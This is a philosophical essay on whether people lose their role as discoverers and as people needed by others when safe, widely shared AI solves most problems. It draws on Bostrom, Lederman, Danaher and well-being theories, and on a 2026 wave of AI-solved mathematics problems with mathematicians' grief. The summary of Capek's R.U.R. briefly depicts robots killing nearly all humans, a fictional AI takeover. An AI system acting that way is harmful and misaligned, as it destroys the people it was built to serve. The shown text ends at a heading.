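# What could be lost even if the transition to advanced AI goes well, including people's role as problem-solvers

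## What a loss within a good outcome would be

Most of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence concerns what could go wrong, such as systems that nobody can control, misuse, and workers left with no income. A smaller literature, much of it by philosophers, starts from the assumption that advanced AI is safe, everyone shares in what it produces, and it solves most of the problems people now work on. The dispute is over whether people would still lose something that matters, above all their role as the ones who make discoveries and meet one another's needs.

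In a hypothetical case, a marine biologist has spent thirty years trying to work out how eels find their way back to the sea where they spawn. One morning she learns that an AI system has answered the question overnight. The answer is correct and free to read, and fisheries managers begin using it that week. She keeps her job and salary, nobody is poorer, and many people are better off. But she will never be the one who worked it out, and no extra effort will change that.

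In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom said he had thought since his late teens that philosophy has a deadline, after which machines or enhanced humans will do it far better. He therefore chose questions where having the answer now might matter more than having it in a few hundred years. But he also suggested that people with very long lives might want to leave some mysteries unsolved for a while, like the last bottles of a scarce champagne. Saving them makes sense only if finding an answer has some value apart from having it.

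### The terms of the question

Philosophers call a thing's value instrumental if it comes from what the thing leads to, and non-instrumental if the thing is valuable for its own sake. The eel research had instrumental value because it would help people look after eels, and the machine's answer provides all of that help. If finding out the answer was also valuable for its own sake, the biologist has still suffered a non-instrumental loss.

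A successful transition here means one in which advanced AI is safe, its gains are widely shared, and people live long, free and materially secure lives. This definition excludes poverty from job loss, a takeover by AI and deliberate misuse, but it doesn't assume that success is likely. A reader of *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, by Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, objected that many people might be too worried about food and shelter to worry about meaning. Lederman agreed that the distribution of the gains was the more important practical question, but he was interested in the best case because it raises the separate question of whether such lives would really be good. Daniel Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review on a Times of Israel reader blog, is more suspicious and asks who the utopia is for. That is a serious doubt about whether a successful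 transition will happen, but it doesn't change what people would lose if one did.

Three claims about loss are easy to confuse. The weakest is that people would feel a loss. A stronger claim is that something valuable would be gone. The strongest is that the world would be worse on balance, because nothing else could make up for what was gone. Lederman thinks everyone should accept that the end of all needed work would deprive humanity of something valuable, and he reserves the name "hardline pessimists" for people who hold that nothing could compensate for it. He himself thinks that enough of some other good can make up for the loss. He adds that people can reasonably grieve for something while knowing that its passing was for the best.

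### Two older versions

John Stuart Mill, later the leading English utilitarian, asked himself a version of the question in the autumn of 1826. He was 20, as the essay *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* notes, and already devoted to reforming society. In the *Autobiography* chapter *A Crisis in My Mental History*, Mill recalls imagining that all the changes in institutions and opinions he hoped for could be completed instantly, and asking himself whether this would be a great joy to him. "An irrepressible self-consciousness distinctly answered, 'No!'" He had expected to find happiness in continually pursuing the goal, and once the goal no longer appealed to him, he could find no interest in the means.

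Mill's answer is weak evidence about utopia. By his own account he was in a dull state of nerves in which ordinary pleasures had gone flat, and a person in that state might say no to almost anything. His question remains more relevant than his answer, because he imagined complete success and still had to ask whether he would be glad of it. Bill Gates, whom Lederman quotes, has asked nearly the same thing about a peaceful world in which hunger and disease had been solved: "What purpose would humans have then?"

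Two characters take the two sides in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Capek that introduced the modern use of the word "robot". In the first act Harry Domin, the general manager of the company that makes the robots, promises that within ten years they will produce so much corn and cloth that there will be no poverty, and everybody will be free from worry and the degradation of labour. Alquist, the company's engineer, does not dispute the forecast but objects to what would be lost if it came true. He replies that "there was something good in service and something great in humility", and a kind of virtue in toil.

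Later in the play, the robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he was a worker. He then tries in vain to rediscover the formula for making more robots. These events don't settle the matter, because they depict a takeover, while Alquist's point in the first act was about the plan succeeding.

### Bostrom's ladder

The fullest modern treatment is Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024). Unlike his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), which was about how advanced AI might go wrong, it supposes a good outcome. It arranges possible good futures by how much they still require of people.

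The lowest rung consists of societies that are simply well run. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* says they still have problems but handle them better. People still fall ill and die, for instance, but patients get excellent free care.

A post-scarcity society has plenty of everything, but people must still work to make use of it. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Anthony Cuthbertson remarks in *AI and the meaning of life* that, by their standards, a household with a full refrigerator and a delivery app already lives there. Someone still has to deliver the food, though, and abundance does not end work by itself. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted almost a century ago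 that growing wealth would leave people scarcely needing to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people work perhaps 25% less than they did then and have taken most of the gain as extra consumption.

In a post-work society machines do the jobs. People may well go on wanting more than they have: two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world cannot both be satisfied, however much the economy grows. But wanting more is no reason to take a job if AI does everything better and more cheaply, because nobody will pay for the labour. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who has no need to work and still has to brush his teeth. (Accounts of the book differ over labels. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, files near-costless automation of all economically valuable work under "post-scarcity".)

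In the next stage, which Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, no human effort is needed for any practical purpose, not even brushing one's teeth. The stage after that is what he calls a plastic utopia, where people can also reshape their bodies and mental states at will.

The step from post-work to post-instrumental matters most for the argument, and Bostrom marks it by separating shallow from deep redundancy. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, explains that in shallow redundancy machines do everything that people now do for money, and do it better, faster and more cheaply. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Bostrom's examples are priests, politicians and prostitutes, though Chace points out that some of these could go too if machines became conscious. People who are redundant in this shallow sense still have good practical reasons to garden, study, keep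 fit and bring up children. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom finds the problem of shallow redundancy "relatively superficial".

Deep redundancy removes the practical reasons as well. Exercise is the simplest case. Most people who run do it at least partly to stay fit, but in Bostrom's example tiny robots condition the body during sleep, so nobody would need to run for fitness.

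Study would also become unnecessary once a machine could write knowledge directly into the brain, though Bostrom thinks this would be very hard. The machine would have to read the current state of perhaps trillions of synapses and interpret what they encode. It would then have to find changes that add the new knowledge without damaging old memories or altering the person's character, and make those changes physically. He thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, the best ways to change one's mind remain the old ones, such as reading, thinking and talking. Shallow redundancy could therefore come long before deep redundancy is complete.

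Child-rearing is the hardest case to accept. If a machine were a better parent in every respect, Bostrom writes, "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by doing the job yourself. But in the interview with Bi, he named relationships as one of the more plausible remaining sources of purpose, because continuing a bond with a particular person may have value that a better substitute would lack, even if the child never noticed the switch. Lederman similarly suggests that much of what parents do meets small needs, and that the good of helping one another might outweigh the harm of doing it somewhat worse than a robot would.

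All three examples separate reasons that normally occur together. People say they value parenting or learning for its own sake, and they may be right, but Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, another account of the book, points out how much of the value of such activities is instrumental. They lose much of their appeal once a person's involvement no longer helps. Bostrom told Greenberg that practical necessities have held people together as an exoskeleton holds an insect's soft parts together. His reply to deep redundancy relies partly on artificial purpose, meaning goals that people adopt for the sake of pursuing them, as in a game.

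Some readers doubt that the top of the ladder deserves so much attention. Chace finds a fully solved world implausible, since solving one problem has always revealed others. Hammerton expects many readers to think the whole subject a low priority. Bostrom, whom Hammerton quotes, defends extreme cases as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator" that breaks values into their parts. That seems fair as a method. But the biologist's loss does not depend on nanobots, because an AI system could answer her question while she still had a job, went to the gym and took her children to school.

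### What might be lost

At least five different things could be at stake, and each resembles a practical harm that a successful transition would rule out.

Achievement is a worthwhile result that a person brings about through their own skill and effort. Losing it is different from losing skills, though the two are easily confused. If biologists stopped practising, nobody could step in when the machines failed. That danger is real but instrumental, and regular training would deal with it. Training would not restore the chance for achievement if every question in biology had already been answered, however skilled the biologists remained.

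Being needed means meeting a real need of others that would otherwise go unmet or be met less well. It differs from achievement, since a climber may achieve a great deal without meeting anyone's need, and a parent who sits up with a feverish child is needed without achieving anything remarkable. Bostrom mentions the pride people take in being a breadwinner, or in thinking that their family benefits from having them around. Greenberg gave a smaller example, of a friend who told him that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she no longer felt this way about all her friends.

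Lost income and lost bargaining power are different harms that resemble this one. Smith cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that elites, who once needed the masses as workers, soldiers and farmers, may abandon them when that need ends. Secure rights and a share of the wealth would address that danger, but they wouldn't help Greenberg if his friend stopped calling.

Priority is being the first to discover or do something. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, after hauling his sledges much of the way by hand, and found that Roald Amundsen had been there a month earlier. Scott's journey was an achievement by any standard, but it lacked what he called "the reward of priority". Prizes, fame and job offers usually go to whoever is first. A committee could hand those out on some other basis, but it could not make Scott first. Lederman observes that "a territory,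 once seen, can't be seen first again", so human discoverers also use up the supply of firsts, as Amundsen did at the Pole. AI might take the chance to be first from everyone at once.

People who never discover anything can still share in a common project. Lederman says he is no star player, but understands enough of what the best minds are doing to feel part of the advance of knowledge. He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. A related practical worry is that people who cannot follow the research cannot catch its errors. But even if there were no errors to catch, Lederman would no longer understand enough of the research to feel part of it.

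The last candidate, authorship of history, belongs to humanity as a whole. Until now people have shaped their societies, for good and ill, through their own decisions and work. If AI systems came to do most of both, humanity's later history could go very well and yet not be humanity's own doing. People could also lose power and have to live with bad decisions, but a successful transition rules out that danger by assumption.

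As of December 2026, people still do most things on Bostrom's ladder for themselves, from paid work to bringing up children. But AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the biologist's morning is much less hypothetical than it was a year ago.

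## Mathematics in 2026, where AI took over much of the problem-solving

In 2026, AI took over much of the problem-solving in mathematics. Progress before then was slow by comparison. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them were reclassified from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of those were old solutions that had been rediscovered. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones that mark the limits of what people know.

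### From May to November

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model settled one of the central questions in discrete geometry. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n, and the model found a counterexample. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the episode in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. His former student Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem, and it returned a proof a few pages long, which experts found correct. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction a great deal. Aaronson considered the possibility that AI might only be finding results that people had missed by accident, since they had mostly tried to prove Erdős right and hardly any discrete geometers knew the algebraic number theory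 needed to prove him wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier, such a result would have been enough to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job. Days later Terence Tao, the field's best-known mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had brought on "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists two more conjectures settled that month, one 30 years old and the other 153. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results and said that finding all of them cost roughly $2,000. According to a Forbes report quoted by Slashdot, each problem had been open for at least ten years, and each solution came with a certificate that a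 machine could check.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution shows that they can, under a smooth outside force. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, only one of which had been solved before, some twenty years earlier. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the answer in 88 hours. It also reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

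On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Of all the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing.

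On 20 November, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that the proof runs to some 17 million lines of Lean. A month earlier, Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. At almost the same time as the proof, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript. Of the real cases, this mathematician's is the closest to the eel biologist's.

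*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best measure of the whole run of results. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. But counting mentions favours problems with a name and a short statement. Much of mathematics consists of building theories, where there may be no agreed question to resolve, so the share of these problems resolved doesn't measure how much of mathematics AI has completed.

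### What mathematicians said they had lost

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote that he did not expect to "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes this among many messages of grief, confusion and fear. Aaronson can still prove theorems and still has his professorship, but he expects that any theorem he proves from now on could have been proved without him.

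Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, used the five stages of grief to describe his colleagues' mood in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He found the first four well represented. Under depression he listed a faculty member working on fluids who called the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing", a postdoc who was thinking of leaving research because of what it was about to become, and a PhD student who had been stuck on a lemma, a small intermediate result. ChatGPT proved the lemma at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was.

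Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field, even though he has a personal stake in what AI does to it. He had set out to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and his previous post was titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it". Matt Baker is nearly as positive. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), he calls AI a fantastic tool for him at this stage of his career, and he has used it to prove new theorems. He also worries about protecting what needs protecting before it is gone for good.

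Some reactions are hard to classify as either grief or delight. Roman Sauer, whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick from ergodic theory that he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun. After the October release, he found it in the model's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. His work had mattered to both solutions, though he had no part in producing them. He called them deeply creative and said he was stunned.

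### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Most of the public discussion came from people with permanent posts. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, surveyed people without such posts for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. According to DeepTech, they first meant to poll their own department and write it a letter, but the questionnaire spread to other universities. 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly American, answered it anonymously, almost all of them before the release of 6 October.

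The most quoted question was whether respondents' probability of staying in academic mathematics after their current degree or post had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the answers to this question and several others.

| Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
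| Securing a tenured or tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, while six said they would be "very happy". Many use AI anyway. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that, among those who gave details, 85% use it to search the literature and 54% use it to prove specific results. More than 60% of those who use AI pay for a subscription themselves, which DeepTech attributes mostly to fear of falling behind.

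The true share of early-career mathematicians who are losing heart could be a good deal lower than the survey suggests, because people chose whether to take part and those most upset had the most reason to. The survey itself describes its sample as unrepresentative. Although 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to. However, the survey's timing biases its figures downward, since hardly any of the answers reflect the October results and none reflects the Riemann proof.

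A larger difficulty is that most of the answers mix non-instrumental loss with worries about work. Someone who expects never to get a job will lose motivation for that reason alone. The survey comes closest to separating the two in a question about "proof digestion", the suggestion that people could turn machine proofs into clear explanations, concepts and textbooks. More than half said they would rather leave than do mathematics of that kind. This looks like evidence that a role in mathematics isn't enough if people no longer make the discoveries. But some respondents also doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people to explain machine proofs, and expected AI to take over the explaining too, so the answers to this question also reflect worries about work.

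The answer is also odd because, when the survey asked why they had chosen mathematics, respondents put deep understanding and beauty ahead of solving problems, which came third. Proof digestion is nearly all understanding, so one might expect them to like it. One respondent may have explained why they don't by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountaintops. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but a person who has never touched the rock in the valley will not know why the bridge has to stand where it does. If that view is typical, they want the understanding that comes from having searched for the proof themselves.

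### Sorting the complaints

Most of what mathematicians complained about in 2026 would go away if every mathematician had a job for life, AI companies credited every idea they used and left unpublished ones alone, and each machine proof came with a clear explanation.

The largest potential loss is jobs. One survey respondent compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoc costs with $2,000 of AI credits for a professor, and thought a university would find the choice obvious. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that mathematics may advance without the profession surviving. That would be a disaster for mathematicians, but an ordinary one that money could prevent.

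Credit is partly like this. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT want mathematicians to give up what they call an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they propose hiring people based on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. Getting a job would then no longer depend on being first, but mathematicians beaten to a result by AI would still have lost priority, as Scott did at the Pole.

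A newer fear is that someone will use AI to solve a problem others have shared but not yet published. According to DeepTech, one respondent's research group showed a visitor a problem it had been working on for months, and they agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents have stopped listing future directions at the end of their papers, or have become wary of discussing their work over tea. Strong enough norms could solve this problem, as they largely did when mathematicians competed only with other people.

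The complaint that AI proofs are unreadable may be the most temporary. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who refuses to use AI, points to elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists classify by "rank". The people who found a curve of rank 29 explained it geometrically, whereas the AI results for ranks 30 and 31 were only equations. Buzzard's Xena post, which draws on William Thurston's view that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, describes this only as the state of things "at this point in time". Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof within days.

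The PhD student's lemma is different. Nobody took the student's job, credit or idea, and a lemma is usually short enough to read. The student got what they had been looking for, sooner than they would have found it themselves, and felt worse. Aaronson's remark would also still apply after the repairs. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Apoorva Panidapu remembers finding joy and friendships at summer mathematics camps by struggling with hard problems with others. That might survive, since people could still hold the camps and set the problems. But it is an open question whether the struggle would feel the same if it never led to problems that no human or machine had solved.

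Tarik Aougab raises a similar but distinct objection in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026). He holds that mathematics is a human practice by definition, so a machine producing many truths would not by itself keep mathematics alive. He demands that people have ample opportunity to study and think about it. Secure posts and good teaching would meet that demand even if AI proved every new theorem first, but they would do nothing to address Aaronson's objection.

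A sceptic will say that the remaining loss is only one of status. Hyman Rosen, a retired reader who commented on Aaronson's post in May, pointed out that most people can't prove or even understand advanced theorems, and don't feel irrelevant. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a good life requires being among the best at something. But Rosen attributed his own contentment partly to having been moderately useful to employers and having helped to raise a son, which are both ways of being needed. His comment suggests that people can be content without proving theorems, but it doesn't show whether they could be content if they weren't useful to anyone.

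### How far the case generalises

Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians may be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can confirm a proof of 17 million lines that no person has read, which is a large part of why the change came so fast. Someone still has to give a new drug to patients and wait for the results, so people could have necessary work in medicine for longer, even if AI had most of the ideas.

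Mathematics also has few people urgently waiting for its answers. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he was sure some would follow once people understood the ideas. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members commit to not publishing AI-generated results, complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". People mocked the complaint, but it at least makes sense in mathematics, whereas cancer researchers could not say the same about a cure, because patients have been asking for one. The loss in mathematics therefore has unusually little to offset it, and the balance may be different in medicine.

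The case also provides little evidence about being needed by other people. When Aaronson writes of being needed, he means that a theorem would otherwise have gone unproved, and in most cases nobody was suffering for lack of it. A nurse or a parent, by contrast, is needed by a particular person. Mathematics in 2026 does provide good early evidence about achievement and priority, from a few thousand people who care about both far more than most.

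Mathematicians' experience with those two goods probably does carry over to other sciences. Go players went through something similar when machines overtook them, but djbinder notes that they can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem, once proved, stays proved. Discoveries in biology are like theorems in this respect. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that biologists' language, training and incentives seem completely foreign to him, but that their excitement when a new pattern turns up does not.

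## The view that results are what matters

The student whose lemma ChatGPT proved still has a proof of the lemma. On one view, that is all the student had good reason to want, and the unhappiness, though real, rests on a mistake. The same would apply to the eel biologist, because people wanted to know how eels find their way and now they do, no matter who found out. Similarly, a pacemaker helps a patient whether or not its designer found the work fulfilling.

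### Fleming and the alien

The best argument for this view comes from Lederman, who partly hopes the view is wrong. He grew up in a house where scientists were heroes, and came to believe that figuring something out was one way for a life to go well. If so, discovery is good in itself, and humanity will permanently lose something valuable if machines make all the remaining discoveries.

Lederman tests the idea that discovery is good in itself with the case of Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved thousands, perhaps millions, of lives. Lederman thinks that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, we still wouldn't judge Fleming's life to have been any worse, because Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien relieved none. He concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding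 itself, and the solution to a practical problem.

This is a strong argument about whether being first matters, though the alien is so remote that Fleming is still the first human to discover penicillin. If a doctor in Leeds had found it in 1890 and left the notes in a drawer, more people might feel that Fleming had lost a little. In a reply to a reader, Lederman mentioned an Everest climber who told him that mountaineers generally agree it is very special to do something first. But even if Fleming did lose something, that loss would be small compared with the lives he saved.

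The argument does much less to show that being needed is unimportant. The alien's discovery did nothing for patients on Earth, who still needed penicillin and got it because of Fleming's work. The thought experiment therefore takes away Fleming's priority but not the need for him, whereas an AI that solved the problem first would take away both. A closer parallel would be aliens delivering penicillin to every hospital in 1927, the year before Fleming noticed the mould. Patients would be better off because they would get the drug sooner, but Fleming would have saved nobody with it, and it is much harder to believe that his life would have gone just as well.

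The problem is that "what they bring about" could mean either that the suffering ended or that Fleming ended it. Patients have reason to care mainly that it ended. But when Lederman explains why Fleming's life was no worse, he relies on Fleming being the one who ended it. If that is what made the life good, a machine that relieves the suffering before a person does takes away what Lederman was praising. He accepts something close to this, since he holds that service, unlike discovery, is good in itself.

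Lederman's list of what discoveries bring about also makes it hard to claim that nothing is lost. AI can solve the practical problem, and people can understand the answer if someone explains it well. But no person gets the joy of discovering it. For a theorem with no known use, that joy could be a large part of the discovery's value. Other joys might make up for it, but it would still be a loss.

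### The charge of narcissism

Lederman has a harsher argument against people who mourn the end of work that others need. If nobody needs help, that is because nobody is sick, suffering or in want. He thinks regretting this because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero" would be a strange kind of narcissism.

Lederman criticises the young Karl Marx, among others. In notebooks from 1844, Marx described how people come to recognise others in themselves by producing what others need, and so achieve their full human nature. On this view, people could never fully achieve it if nobody needed their work. Lederman calls such laments "misplaced machismo" and blames the professional culture he shares with Marx.

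People who would rather the suffering continued can't easily answer the charge of narcissism. An oncologist who hoped that nobody would cure cancer would be a bad doctor and arguably a bad person. But another oncologist could work for the cure, celebrate when it came, and still lose what had made their own days useful, and it isn't narcissistic to notice that loss. The charge also has little force in pure mathematics, where an unproved theorem usually hurts nobody. Upbringing may explain why professional people value being useful, but that doesn't show they are wrong to, since upbringing also explains why people value kindness.

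### Danaher's case against work

A defender of results can also argue that most work is nothing like Fleming's. Lederman describes Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that would leave him some time for himself. He cycled to Tibet and back, began reading philosophy, and in 2021 wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which spread quickly among overworked young people in China.

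John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hasten the day when nobody has to do it. In "The Case Against Work", an essay in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, he defines work as activity that people perform for economic reward or in the hope of it. This includes unpaid internships but excludes slavery, subsistence farming and unpaid work at home.

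Danaher argues that the labour market in most developed countries has settled into a pattern that makes work very bad for many people, and that the pattern is getting worse. He doesn't think work is inherently bad. Workers and employers each do what is rational for them, and the combined result harms most workers. Because the problem is the pattern, changing jobs often means trading one bad arrangement for another.

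Danaher's first complaint is that employers have too much power over workers. Many low-paid workers put up with bag searches, drug tests and arbitrary schedules that citizens would not accept from a government. The insurer Aetna paid employees a bonus if they could prove they had slept at least eight hours a night. Even if an employer never abuses this power, workers must keep the employer happy because it could. Danaher also argues that work is becoming less secure, because companies increasingly outsource tasks such as payroll and security to firms that offer short contracts with few benefits. Finally, he objects that work takes over unpaid time. His own contract specified 37.5 hours a week, but he felt guilty whenever he left his desk, since the insight that made his career might be in the next paper. He adds that students learn to choose even their hobbies for how they will look to employers.

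These are good reasons to be glad if jobs disappear, provided people still have an income. But they have little bearing on whether people are needed. Danaher's definition leaves out caring for an ageing parent at home, for example, because the carer has no employer or contract. He objects mostly to the conditions under which people are useful to one another, and secure incomes could remove the worst of those conditions while people remained useful. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, contrasts writers who find work under capitalism always meaningless with mainstream economists who find it meaningful. Each view could be true of some jobs, or of some hours in the same job.

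*Our Servants Will Do That For Us* (2026) argues that machines won't take over only drudgery, because meaningful work is about as hard to automate.

In the same book, Danaher argues that automating life more generally threatens human flourishing, because machines can block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything themselves. He therefore supports only part of the view that results are what matters. He welcomes the end of paid work, but thinks people would then need something to replace what automation took from the rest of life.

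### What makes a life go well

Whether the biologist has lost anything depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, which have different implications for her case.

According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. On his account, the biologist loses something only if she ends up with less pleasure or more pain than she would have had otherwise. If gardening gives her as much pleasure as the eels would have, she loses nothing. Hedonism is therefore the clearest support for the claim that nothing is lost.

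Mill's version of hedonism is less reassuring. He thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, so the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. If the pleasure of discovery is one of these higher pleasures, no amount of a lower pleasure like sunbathing could replace it. But another higher pleasure might, perhaps including the pleasure of reading and understanding an AI's answer.

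Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine could give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You would not know you were on the machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine would give them only the experience of it.

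A version of the eel case raises the same issue. Suppose an AI works out the answer, keeps it secret, and plants clues so that the biologist finds it for herself a year later. She dies believing that the world would not know the answer without her. Her life feels exactly like a real discoverer's, so a hedonist should think it went just as well. Anyone who thinks she missed something must hold that it matters whether she was actually needed. Nozick's own example is better evidence about achievement than about being needed, because someone who really writes a novel has done something that the person on the machine has not, even if nobody needed another novel.

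Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from games and books when they aren't aiming at pleasure and believe these things are worthwhile in their own right. Such beliefs are useful, so people would probably hold them strongly even if they were false. This gives some reason to distrust the reaction to Nozick's machine, but it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the example.

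Desire theories avoid the problem because, on these theories, people are better off when they actually get what they want, not when they only seem to. If the biologist only wanted the eel question answered, the AI has given her that. But if she wanted to answer it herself, the AI has made that impossible, and she has lost something no matter how cheerful she feels.

In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) builds such a desire into an economic model, in which workers value both producing something useful and knowing that the output depends on them. Once a machine could credibly replace them, they lose some of that knowledge, even if the firm keeps them. Higher pay makes up for the loss if wages adjust fully, but workers bear some of it if wages adjust only partly. Inventors may profit from inventions that lower welfare overall. Gans assumes the desire, so the model isn't evidence of how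 many real workers have it, but it shows how automation could harm people who keep their jobs.

Desire theories have trouble with a case imagined by the philosopher John Rawls, in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some desire theories imply that counting grass would be the best life for her. They also imply that a mathematician displaced by AI would lose nothing if she came to want that life instead. Most people who find this hard to believe probably think that proving theorems is better for her than counting grass, whatever she happens to want. A related objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people want to write a great novel because they think it would be good, so their wanting it isn't what makes it good. If that is right, mathematicians' desire to contribute does not settle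 whether contributing is good for them.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. The psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed that his field study positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. If accomplishment belongs on the list, people who lose the chance of it are worse off even if they never miss it. If knowledge belongs there but accomplishment doesn't, the biologist can get everything she needs by reading the machine's paper. Lederman's argument about Fleming in effect supports keeping understanding on the list but leaving discovery off.

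Critics say it is elitist to use such lists to tell people what is good for them. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Hyman Rosen, the retired reader of Aaronson's blog, also commented on Lederman's essay that he is happy looking for low-key entertainment rather than meaning. Under a hybrid theory, he might lose nothing when AI makes all the discoveries, while a young mathematician who badly wanted to make one would lose a great deal.

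### The reversal test

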